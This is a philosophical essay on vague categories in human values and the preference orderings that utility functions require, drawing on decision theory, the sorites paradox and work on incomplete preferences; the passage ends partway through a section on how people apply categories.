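# Vague categories in human values and the preference ordering a utility function needs

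## Values put in words and values put in numbers

People usually describe what they value in ordinary words, such as "a restful night", "a tasteful flat" or "the good of every person". Decision theorists, who study how to choose well, use numbers instead. They suppose that an agent ranks the possible outcomes, and they look for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Ordinary words have borderline cases, but of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can turn the words into numbers without losing something, and about what is at fault if nobody can.

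An example in Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* illustrates most of the difficulty. A person wants a restful night's sleep but would also like to stay up as late as that allows.

The wish for a restful night can be described as a wish that the night fall into a category, a grouping of things under one concept. Elson calls this kind of desire "binary", meaning that it is satisfied if the thing has the feature and unsatisfied if it does not. The wish to stay up late is a graded desire, which Elson calls "essentially comparative". A graded desire is for more or less of something, with no threshold that counts as success. The sleeper wants to stay up later rather than less late, but there is no hour at which she has simply got what she wanted.

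The other way to describe the wish for rest is to drop the word "restful" and rank complete outcomes. A possible world is a complete way things could be, with every detail settled, or a "single, maximally inclusive, all-encompassing situation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Possible Worlds*). In one world the sleeper turns out the light at 11:40, wakes twice and gets up at seven. In another she turns it out at 11:41 and nearly everything else is the same. A proposition is a partial description, true in some possible worlds and false in others. "She sleeps at least seven hours" is true in many worlds that differ in other details, such as the weather or the neighbour's dog. *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (Spencer, 2022) sets out the familiar way of making this exact, in which a proposition is a set of possible worlds and is true if the set contains the one world that is actual.

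A preference compares two such items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", which differs from finding X good or wanting X. An agent who prefers neither of two worlds may be indifferent between them, in which case she ranks them equally. To rank all the worlds, the sleeper would have to either prefer one world or be indifferent for every pair, including the 11:40 and 11:41 worlds.

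A simple rule would turn the wish for a restful night into a ranking if "restful" were a sharp category. The rule places every world with a restful night above every world without one, other things being equal, and ranks worlds on the same side equally. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives this rule for someone who wants a tasteful flat and makes no further distinction among tasteful flats. "Restful" and "tasteful" are not sharp, so the rule does not work perfectly for either.

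### Borderline cases and the heap

A category is vague if it has borderline cases, where nothing clearly settles whether the category applies. Eight hours of unbroken sleep make a restful night and ninety minutes do not, but for many people the answer is unclear at around five and a half hours. Words that don't describe amounts can be vague too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a receptacle that could be a vase or a bowl. Its other example is the elevator, because people disagree about whether it is a vehicle and are also inconsistent in their own answers.

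A principle of tolerance seems to hold for vague categories: a small enough change never alters whether the category applies. In Thoma's example, replacing one ornate golden door handle in a flat with bad fixtures can't turn the flat from non-tasteful to tasteful. Similarly, one minute of sleep doesn't seem to make the difference between a restful night and an unrestful one.

Each application of tolerance looks harmless, and a long enough run of them leads to absurdity. To see this one needs a sorites series, a row of items with tiny steps between neighbours that runs from a clear case of a category to a clear non-case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains, the items must also lie along a dimension that decides whether the category applies, such as height for "tall" or age for "old". The name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap", and historians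 usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, states it with sand:

- Ten billion grains of sand make a heap.
- Whatever the number *n*, if *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains make one too.
- Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

Pummer calls the opening premise "initiation", because it supplies the clear case, and the general premise "tolerance". The reasoning needs only the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Ten billion grains are a heap, so 9,999,999,999 are; since those are a heap, 9,999,999,998 are; and after 9,999,999,999 such steps a single grain is a heap. The argument also runs in the opposite direction. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so there are no heaps. The same reasoning applies to sleep. If a night with 480 minutes of sleep is restful, and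 losing one minute never makes a restful night unrestful when everything else about the night is held fixed, then a night with no sleep is restful.

Elson reports wide agreement that the tolerance premise is false, however compelling it feels, so it is the obvious premise to reject. But in ordinary logic, if it is false that every heap is still a heap after losing a grain, then for some number *n*, *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 do not. That seems to be the sharp boundary that "heap" was supposed to lack.

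In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists three of the most popular responses. Epistemic theorists accept that there is a sharp boundary but hold that nobody can know where it is. Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so "this is a heap" becomes gradually less true as grains are removed. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true on every precisification, meaning every admissible way of drawing a sharp boundary for the category.

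### Ambiguity, ignorance and generality

People often use the word "vague" for three things other than vagueness, and each would need a different fix.

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings. "Child" can mean offspring or immature offspring, and a speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant. If she meant immature offspring, there are still borderline cases. She can't remove them by announcing that she meant "anyone under eighteen", because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, that isn't one of the word's literal meanings. Her listeners would take her to be bending the word for a purpose. Similarly, "a quiet night" can mean one without noise or one without incident, and asking the speaker which she meant doesn't settle how much noise is too much. Some theorists classify vagueness as a special kind of ambiguity because one vague expression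 corresponds to many more precise ones, but even then the speaker can't resolve it by saying what she had in mind.

Ignorance means not knowing a settled fact. A sleeper may not know how long she slept, though a watch could have told her. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have distinct fingerprints. The Stanford entry on vagueness describes such cases as borderline only relative to a method of finding out. No method could settle an absolute borderline case. Charles Sanders Peirce made this distinction in a 1902 dictionary article, where he attributed the uncertainty of a vague statement to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", rather than to anyone's ignorance.

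Spencer illustrates the difference with Harry, who has exactly 30,000 hairs on his head and is supposed to be borderline bald. Someone who knows the count, and every other precise fact about Harry's scalp, can still reasonably be unsure whether he is bald, and more measurement won't help. An epistemic theorist will reply that this uncertainty is still ignorance, because the person doesn't know where the boundary of "bald" lies. This disagreement about what vagueness is makes less difference to the sleeper than one might expect. On either account, she could know everything about her night that a laboratory could record and still not know whether to call it restful.

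A general term covers a wide range of cases, but it can still have sharp boundaries. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers, yet every whole number either is prime or isn't. "Between one pound and a million pounds" also has exact limits, though it is a very uninformative answer to a question about price and many people would call it vague. Of the three, generality is the most important to distinguish from vagueness in discussing values, because by itself it doesn't interfere with a ranking. A person who wants at least seven hours' sleep and doesn't mind how she gets them has a very general desire, but she can rank all the nights that meet it equally and put them above all the nights that don't.

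### Three separate claims

With the terms in place, it is possible to pull apart three claims that are easy to run together.

The claim that nobody can fully specify human preferences without using vague categories gets much of its support from Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They define a vague project as one that is not completed at any definite point, and they hold that "most of our projects and ends are vague". Their central example is writing a book, where both what counts as good enough and how long is too long are vague. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), disputes this. It calls the goal of reaching some vague level of sufficiency strange, and suggests that supposedly vague aims are merely graded, as the wish to avoid pain is.

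Elson's distinction can be used to test whether a particular desire is binary or graded. Once a desire can no longer be fully satisfied, it still gives a reason to prefer some of the remaining options if it is graded, but not if it is binary. For example, someone who wants a restful night might still be up at four in the morning with an alarm set for seven. A restful night is no longer possible, so a purely binary desire for one would give her no reason to go to bed. Most people would still go to bed because they wanted the rest, which suggests that much of this desire is graded.

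The blog post may well be right about sleep, but that would not show that human preferences are free of vague categories. Thoma observes that attitudes which come in degrees often still sort things into ordered classes with vague borders, from very tacky through neutral to very tasteful. "More restful than" plausibly has borderline cases too, for instance when one night's sleep is longer and the other's is less interrupted.

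Another claim, a mathematical one, is that a utility function can represent preferences only if they form a complete and transitive ordering, meaning one with no gaps or cycles. This leaves open whether anyone has such an ordering or ought to have one.

The remaining claim is that it is a conceptual mistake to value a category directly, meaning for its own sake and not as shorthand for the things that usually come with it. The criticism applies to someone who still cares whether a night counts as restful when the hours she slept, how often she woke and how she felt at breakfast are all held fixed. Nobody objects to her saying "restful" because it is quicker than listing those things.

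In *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), Andrew Bacon holds that it is never rational to desire something vague for its own sake. Spencer argues against this principle but grants that it has some force. Spencer accepts that a strong case can be made that pain matters in itself only if "pain" is precise, but thinks that truth matters even where it is vague. Bacon's principle does not rule out desires for precise things, however odd. According to Spencer, it permits someone to want, for its own sake, that a glass of water be at least 65.72% full, but not that it be at least pretty full.

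In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis (2021) treats categories as parts of a model that makes predictions about the world, and argues that an agent whose utility function is about features of the model has a reason to tamper with the model. A sleeper could satisfy a wish about the word "restful" by coming to count four-hour nights as restful, but she would be just as tired. This problem does not depend on vagueness, because she could do the same with a word that has a sharp boundary.

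One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. The blogger could grant that a utility function needs a gapless ordering but deny that human preferences depend on vague categories. Someone persuaded by Tenenbaum and Raffman could say that human values are thoroughly vague and not mistaken. The mathematical claim is the hardest to reject, because it follows from the properties of numbers once "utility function" means one number for each option. Anyone who rejects it must mean some looser numerical measure, and could still hold any view about valuing categories.

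Even together, the claim about people and the claim about mathematics do not establish the criticism. Suppose that someone's desire for a tasteful flat is vague, and that rationality requires a preference ordering without gaps or cycles. Thoma sees two ways to read this requirement. It could mean that the desire is at fault, and that the flat-hunter should replace "tasteful" with a precise standard. Or the desire could be fine as it is, and rationality could require only that the preferences she forms in order to choose be precise, even if she has to pick an arbitrary cut-off.

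## What a utility function requires of preferences

Whether the flat-hunter needs a cut-off depends on what a utility function requires of preferences. Most decision theorists don't use "utility" in what sounds like its everyday sense, an amount of satisfaction that people consult in order to decide. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) describes the orthodox view, on which utilities are constructed mathematically from preferences. The next question is which preferences make this construction possible.

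*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) treats preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options *x* and *y*, the person answers that she prefers *x*, prefers *y*, or finds them equally desirable. If she prefers *x* or finds them equally desirable, then *x* is at least as good as *y* for her. A utility function *u* represents her preferences if, for every pair, *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* is at least as good as *y* for her. The numbers must therefore reproduce every ranking she has and add none that she lacks.

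### Finitely many options

With a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences that a utility function represents are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. They are also transitive, because if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) and *u*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*z*), then *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*z*).

For the other half, take any complete and transitive preferences and give each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. Suppose that the sleeper likes night *a* best, finds *b* and *c* equally good, and likes *d* least. Night *d* is at least as good as itself only, so it gets 1. Nights *b* and *c* are each at least as good as *b*, *c* and *d*, so they get 3, and *a* gets 4. There are two cases to check to see that this always works:

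- If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity *x* is at least as good as everything that *y* is at least as good as. So *x* has at least as high a number as *y*.
- If *x* is not at least as good as *y*, then by completeness she prefers *y* to *x*. By transitivity, *y* is at least as good as everything that *x* is at least as good as. It is also at least as good as itself, which *x* is not. So *y* has a higher number than *x*.

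Osborne and Rubinstein prove the result with a different construction. They assign 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on, which gives the four nights 3, 2, 2 and 1. These numbers represent the preferences as well as 4, 3, 3 and 1 do, because so far only their order matters.

No utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle. If someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the function would need *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) > *u*(*c*) > *u*(*a*), and no number is larger than itself. People can get into a cycle by following a sensible-looking rule. Suppose a flat-hunter prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of light, quiet and price. From best to worst, the flats rank *a*, *b*, *c* for light; *b*, *c*, *a* for quiet; and *c*, *a*, *b* for price. Then *a* beats *b* on light and price, *b* beats *c* on light and quiet, and *c*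 beats *a* on quiet and price.

Cycles and similar inconsistencies are also common in practice. Osborne and Rubinstein collected about 1,300 responses to a questionnaire that compared nine holiday packages in pairs. Only 15% of the responses contained no violations of transitivity, and the median respondent's answers were inconsistent on six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. One set included the same Paris weekend twice, with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone was indifferent between the two descriptions, but a quarter of the participants still violated transitivity on this set. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out such a violation, and change their answers. This is some evidence that people accept transitivity as a standard even though they often fail to meet it.

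A gap in preferences also blocks representation by a utility function, though less obviously. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which someone has no preference between a career in the army (*a*) and a career in the church (*b*). She prefers *a*+, the same army career with a salary $500 higher, to *a*, but she still has no preference between *a*+ and *b*. If her preferences are transitive, she cannot be indifferent between *a* and *b*, because she would then prefer *a*+ to *b*.

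Any utility function for her must have *u*(*a*+) > *u*(*a*). If *u*(*b*) is higher than *u*(*a*), the function ranks the church above the army at the original salary. If *u*(*b*) is no higher than *u*(*a*), it must be lower than *u*(*a*+), so the function ranks the better-paid army career above the church. Either way, the function ranks two careers that she does not rank.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser kind of representation that allows incomplete preferences. It requires only that *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) whenever a person prefers *x* to *y*, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. Someone who sees only the numbers can't tell which rankings are the person's own and which the function added. For this reason, theorists of incomplete preferences usually work with a set of utility functions.

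### Infinitely many options, and lotteries

There are surely infinitely many possible worlds, since even the moment the sleeper turns out the light could vary continuously. A version of the counting method still works if someone could number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) gives the construction. An option gets ½ if it is better than option 1, a further ¼ if it is better than option 2, a further ⅛ if it is better than option 3, and so on. The total never exceeds 1, and a better option always has a higher total.

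With too many options to number in this way, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954, using a lexicographic preference, in which one feature has absolute priority and another only breaks ties, as later letters do in a dictionary. Suppose a sleeper always prefers a longer night, however small the difference, and prefers an open window only between nights of exactly equal length. For each length, a utility function must give the open-window night a higher number than the closed-window night, and some fraction lies between the two numbers. The intervals for different lengths can't overlap, because a longer night with the window closed is still better than a shorter one with it open. So every possible length would need its own fraction. But Cantor proved that a continuous range contains more lengths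 than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent this preference.

A person who gives one feature absolute priority can still have a utility function if the options are few enough. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a filmgoer choosing among 2,000 seats in 40 rows of 50, who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, to sit far to the left. Fifty times the row number, minus the column number, plus one, is a utility function for her. For infinite sets in general, Aleskerov and colleagues prove that complete and transitive preferences have a utility function if and only if there is a listable collection of options such that, whenever the person prefers *x* to *y*, some member of the collection is no better than *x* and no worse than *y*. Some definite preferences, such as the one about the window, fail this condition, so failing it is not a sign of vagueness.

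These numbers show only the order of the options. To measure how much better one option is than another, decision theorists use lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms exactly when they match expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, along with continuity and independence.

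Continuity means roughly that if she prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* and *q* itself are equally good. This excludes lexicographic preferences, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes, and it also makes utility measurable. In an example from *Utilities*, a textbook chapter, Alice prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. She is indifferent between getting *B* for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of *A* and a 25% chance of *C*. If *A* has utility 1 and *C* has utility 0, then *B* has 0.75. On a scale from 0 to 8, *B* has 6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but on any such scale *B* is three quarters of the way from *C* to *A*.

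Independence means that replacing part of a lottery with something the sleeper prefers, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives a lottery she prefers. Suppose she prefers a quiet hotel to a noisy one, and a coin toss will decide whether she travels or stays at home. She should prefer "the quiet hotel if heads, home if tails" to "the noisy hotel if heads, home if tails", because the choice of hotel makes no difference if the coin lands tails.

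*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives computer-checked proofs of the theorem, describes independence as often the most controversial of the axioms, mainly because of a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires that this shared part not affect which option a person prefers. The problem of vague categories already arises with completeness and transitivity, so the dispute over Allais does not affect it.

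### Sharp categories and unsettled ones

These theorems don't limit what the preferences can be about. Any rule that assigns each possible world a number produces a complete and transitive ordering of worlds. So a category with a sharp boundary can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every world where the category applies and 0 to every other world. Thoma's rule for the tasteful flat amounts to such a function. Similarly, if "restful" meant "at least seven hours of sleep", a world with a night of exactly seven hours would get 1 and a world with one minute less would get 0. Someone with this utility function values the category directly, since no other fact about her sleep matters to her. That may be a strange thing to want, but the ordering is still complete and transitive.

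The function works with lotteries too. A lottery that gives a seven-hour night with probability *p* has an expected utility of 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is *p*, so she would choose whichever lottery made a seven-hour night most likely.

She could also care about other things, and either add terms for them to the function or give the category absolute priority over them. An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein describes someone who prefers every even number to every odd one and, within each group, prefers the larger number. No utility function with whole-number values represents these preferences, because the infinitely many odd numbers from 3 upwards would all need values between the value assigned to 1 and the value assigned to 2. But a function that assigns −1/*n* to each odd number *n* and *n* to each even number *n* does represent them.

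A utility function can therefore express a concern for a category, but only if it is settled which worlds the category applies to. Suppose the sleeper gets five and a half hours, and it is unclear whether the night was restful even when every other detail of the world is settled. The function still has to give that world a number. If it gets 1, it ties with a world where she sleeps for eight hours. If it gets 0, it ties with one where she doesn't sleep at all. If it gets ½, it ranks strictly between the other two, and she is exactly indifferent between it and a coin toss that decides between eight hours and none. Each number gives a definite ranking, but her wish for a restful night doesn't determine which ranking is right.

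An epistemic theorist thinks that "restful" has a sharp but unknowable boundary, so either 1 or 0 is correct. On that view the utility function exists, but nobody could write it down.

### Descriptions that make any behaviour fit

If almost any function is allowed, the requirement may seem to exclude nothing. A possible world includes everything an agent does, so a function can assign 1 to the worlds in which she acts exactly as she does in the actual world and 0 to all others. Her behaviour maximises that function, however erratic it is.

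Broome developed a version of this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using an example that *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice doesn't seem irrational. The usual remedy is to split "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

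But the same remedy works for anyone with cyclic preferences. Filipović imagines Herb, who wants only a good return on his shares but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because of how he feels about each pairing. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen", Herb's cycle disappears too. If every cycle can be removed this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

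Broome answers that two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice is such a difference, if refusing the mountains really is cowardly. The name of the rejected car maker presumably isn't, so Herb's preferences still form a cycle. On this account, rationality requires more than consistency. Someone has to judge which preferences are justified, and that conflicts with the view, inspired by Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself.

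Mamou (2018) tries to avoid this problem in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, arguing that decision theory already assumes that the description of the outcomes includes everything relevant to the agent, and that whether a description is legitimate is a question for a separate theory. Filipović objects that Herb does care which company Fiat was paired with, so his preferences would pass the test. But Filipović also finds Broome's principle hard to apply. Suppose that Maurice would feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then stayed at home to watch a documentary about them. To know whether that feeling makes the outcomes distinct, we must already know whether it is rational for him to care about it. This seems right, so Broome's principle can't sort cases mechanically. But a restriction that is hard to apply still excludes some preferences,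 and without any restriction transitivity would exclude none.

Some fine-grained descriptions of outcomes are useful. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) deals with preferences that depend on what would have happened under a different choice. Critics had called these preferences intransitive and exploitable, but they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms once each outcome includes those alternative results. But Wedgwood points out that the theorem requires the same outcomes to be available as prizes in every lottery, and "home, when mountaineering was on offer" can't be a prize in a lottery where mountaineering was never on offer. If every outcome is tied to the choice in which it arose, too few lotteries are left for the theorem to work.

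More detailed descriptions help even less with gaps in preferences. Splitting "army" and "church" into more specific careers gives the undecided person more pairs to compare but no guidance on how to compare them. If she joins the army, an observer can easily write down a function that gives the army the higher number. That function fits what she did, but it doesn't represent her preferences, because she never preferred the army.

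### Whether reason demands completeness

Completeness looks like a modest demand that a person make up her mind, because someone who has to choose between the army and the church will end up in one, the other, or neither. Wedgwood rejects completeness as a general requirement but grants that it isn't obviously wrong to demand it for the options a person has actually considered.

Some gaps in a person's preferences are due to unfinished thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that can be closed in only one way, perhaps by reflection, from gaps that can be closed in several ways and gaps that can't be closed at all. A person may be unable to say, for example, whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Thinking more is good advice when it would reveal a single answer. A night that is borderline restful seems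 to be a gap that can be closed in several ways, because different admissible cut-offs for "restful" rank the night differently, and thinking harder about sleep doesn't select one.

Defenders of completeness also argue that an agent with gaps in her preferences can trade her way to an outcome worse than one she could have had, which decision theorists call a money pump. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that none of the theorems cited for this conclusion shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to make such choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent who satisfies its axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that anything bad happens to an agent who doesn't satisfy them.

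In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann, the best-known critic of completeness, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. All the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but Aumann found this one hard to accept even as a standard for their preferences. He developed a parallel theory without it, but reported in a 1964 correction that one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a background assumption similar to continuity is made stronger.

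Completeness is much harder to satisfy when preferences must cover lotteries. Even two outcomes give rise to infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability, so a person with complete preferences over them would need infinitely many preferences. Wedgwood doubts that a finite mind could have so many, and argues that rationality can't require the impossible. Wedgwood also takes an argument from the philosopher James Joyce that some goods may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone who believes this about the army and the church could rationally have no preference between them.

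Joyce instead requires only that a person could extend her preferences to a complete ordering without violating the other axioms. The undecided careerist passes this test, since she could place the church above both army careers, below both or between them. Someone with cyclic preferences fails, because adding more preferences never removes the cycle. This seems the better standard, because it gives up completeness but still requires preferences to be consistent with one another. But it also means that several utility functions fit the careerist equally well.

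She can still make choices. Wedgwood describes a rule under which an option is permissible if she prefers no available alternative to it. If all three careers are on offer, she may join the church or take the better-paid army post, but not the army post at the lower salary. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue that decision theory needs rules for such cases. Under the orthodox theory, these agents count as irrational and get no guidance, although gaps in preferences like theirs are common in ordinary life.

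*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, represents incomplete preferences over lotteries by a set of utility functions. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) extends this approach to a setting from quantum theory. The 2026 paper calls completeness "highly artificial" but also urges caution about dropping it. Easwaran derives the preferences an agent ought to have from probabilities and utilities. The method starts with a few clear requirements and adds more in stages, without reversing earlier ones. Some pairs of options remain unranked at the end, and Easwaran leaves open whether further principles could rank them.

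It is hard to tell from the data whether people's preferences have gaps, because most surveys don't let respondents report them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for the comparisons that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people making these comparisons have to pick one of two options and can't answer that the two are incomparable. Even a fully rational person can then look inconsistent, because some of her answers report preferences she doesn't have.

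## Why people's preferences are stated in categories

The person torn between the army and the church cannot fully rank even three options. A utility function over possible worlds requires her to compare every pair of worlds, and there are far too many for anyone to look through. People instead evaluate kinds of situation, such as a restful night or a cruel remark, and judge a particular case by the kinds it belongs to. If the kinds have borderline cases, preferences based on them will probably have unsettled cases too. This is a good argument that people need vague categories in practice. It is less clear whether someone with unlimited memory and patience could replace them.

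### Too many worlds to rank

Pollock argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that no real agent could store its values as a ranking of everything it might care about. If only 300 features of the world mattered to someone, and each was either present or absent, they could combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe, by an estimate Pollock cites. An agent therefore has to work with what Pollock calls situation types, which are propositions such as "she sleeps through the night" that each cover an enormous number of possible worlds. Some computer planners try to work out the best action for every possible state of the world, but Pollock points out that this is feasible only in very simple environments. People start from a goal, which is a situation type they would like the world to fit, and look for plans that would bring it about. Someone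 who wants a restful night thinks about earplugs and an earlier bedtime, and ignores nearly all the other evenings she could have. She may still reject a plan because of its side effects. In Pollock's example, a friend offers vanilla ice cream to anyone who eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would achieve the goal of getting ice cream, but would make the ice cream much less enjoyable.

Ranking types instead of worlds doesn't save space by itself, because there are more types than worlds. A type can require a feature, exclude it or leave it open, so 300 features give 3³⁰⁰ types. Pollock tries to shorten the list by ignoring features that don't matter to a given person, as most don't. "A restful night and a blue pillowcase" can then take the same place in the ranking as "a restful night". But even if only 30 features matter, Pollock calculates that the shortened ranking would need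 2⁶⁰ entries, more than a billion billion. This figure includes contradictory combinations such as "quiet and not quiet". Without them there are still 3³⁰ entries, or about 200 trillion. Pollock cites an estimate that a human brain stores around a billion bits.

Pollock proposes storing numbers for the simple types and adding them up. If 150 features matter, about 300 numbers are enough, plus a note of each exception, such as ice cream after a pickle. A ranking isn't enough, because its places can't be added up. Suppose the sleeper ranks a quiet room above a cool one and a cool one above a dark one. From this ranking alone, she can't decide between a room that is only quiet and one that is both cool and dark. Her ranking fits values of 5 for quiet, 3 for cool and 1 for dark, which make the quiet room better by 5 to 4. It also fits values of 5, 4 and 3, which make the cool, dark room better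 by 7 to 5.

Pollock's argument is about storage, and he does not conclude that people lack the preferences they can't store. They compute a preference when they need one, much as a calculator multiplies numbers without storing a table of answers. So the number of worlds does not by itself make a complete ordering impossible. A rule that adds up 300 numbers gives every combination of features a total, so any two combinations can be compared. But such a rule needs types with sharp boundaries, such as "at least seven hours of sleep", and most of the types people use are vague, like "a restful night".

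### What a category does for a thinker

Someone could in theory store values only for sharp types, such as "at least seven hours of sleep" and "a bedroom below nineteen degrees". People mostly don't, and the purpose of categories helps explain why. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* describes two conflicting aims. An organism benefits if it can predict many properties of a thing from one of them, which favours many narrow categories. It also benefits from ignoring differences irrelevant to what it is doing, which favours fewer, broader ones.

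Davis's 2021 essay on categories illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary factory. A camera system scores each object on a conveyor belt for how blue and how egg-shaped it is, each on an eight-point scale. A more expensive scanner detects whether the object contains vanadium, a metal the factory wants to extract. An engineer could describe the whole supply of objects with a table giving the probability of each of the 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 combinations. The probabilities have to add up to one, so 127 numbers are enough.

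Nearly all the objects fall into two clusters. Davis calls the blue, egg-shaped ones that contain vanadium "bleggs" and the red cubes that don't "rubes". The engineer can therefore replace the table with a model that has three categories, blegg (probability 0.48), rube (0.48) and something else (0.04). Within each category, knowing an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape. The model needs three numbers for the categories, 24 for blueness, 24 for egg-shapedness and six for vanadium, which makes 57, or 47 if we leave out those that follow from the others, as the count of 127 does. The advantage grows quickly as the engineer adds features, because each one multiplies the size of the table but adds only a few numbers to the model.

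The categories also support predictions about unobserved features. Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows an object with the highest score for egg-shapedness. A quarter of bleggs have this score, as do an eighth of the miscellaneous objects and no rubes. The object is therefore a blegg with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.005), or 0.96, and the engineer can predict with 97.5% confidence that the object's blueness is in the top three levels. "Blegg" is a latent variable, a quantity that is inferred and never observed directly. The AI researcher John Wentworth has argued that human values are largely about such variables.

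Categories can carry the same amount of information and still differ in usefulness. Davis gives the example of someone guessing a whole number from one to eight. If she guesses the average of the possible numbers, her expected squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half the possibilities but only reduces the error to 5. Learning whether it is in the lower or upper half rules out just as many and reduces the error to 1.25.

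The same measure works for the factory if one treats the three features as coordinates. Before the engineer knows an object's category, the expected squared error is 13.63. Knowing which of the three compact categories it belongs to reduces the error to 1.38. Davis also tries gerrymandered categories, whose irregular boundaries take in some objects from the wrong cluster. These reduce the error only to 4.12, about three times the error with the compact categories.

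These results depend on which differences matter to the engineer. If nobody cares about colour, the starting error is 6.94, and it falls to 0.69 with the compact categories and 1.81 with the gerrymandered ones. So people's interests help determine which categories are worth having, and the distribution of objects then determines where the boundaries should go. Davis also argues that valuing a category for its own sake is confused, but this doesn't follow from the factory example.

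Davis's model contains no vagueness, because every object comes from exactly one of the three categories and the probability of 0.96 expresses ignorance about which. But the example suggests why human categories have borderline cases. Someone who learns where the two clusters are gains a great deal, but gains very little by also deciding what to call the few objects in between. This explanation works less well for sleep. Nights don't fall into two separate clusters, so borderline cases of "restful" are quite common. People probably leave that boundary open just because fixing it would take effort and they rarely have to decide.

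A category can be useful for prediction without anyone caring about it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) links the two by proposing that human values are concepts that group together situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. Sotala's evidence includes an AI system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Researchers found that its representation of *Space Invaders* placed some different-looking screens close together because they had a similar value for winning points. Sotala presents the definition as preliminary, and one game-playing program is weak evidence about people. But if something like this definition is right, the categories people use to think and the categories they value have a common origin, and we would expect both to have borderline cases.

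### How people apply categories

Many philosophers have assumed that every category has a definition that covers all its members and nothing else. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, traces this assumption to Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates objects that returning weapons to a friend who has gone out of his mind would not be just. Testing a definition this way makes most sense if people already know the right definition, without being able to state it, and use it to judge the examples.

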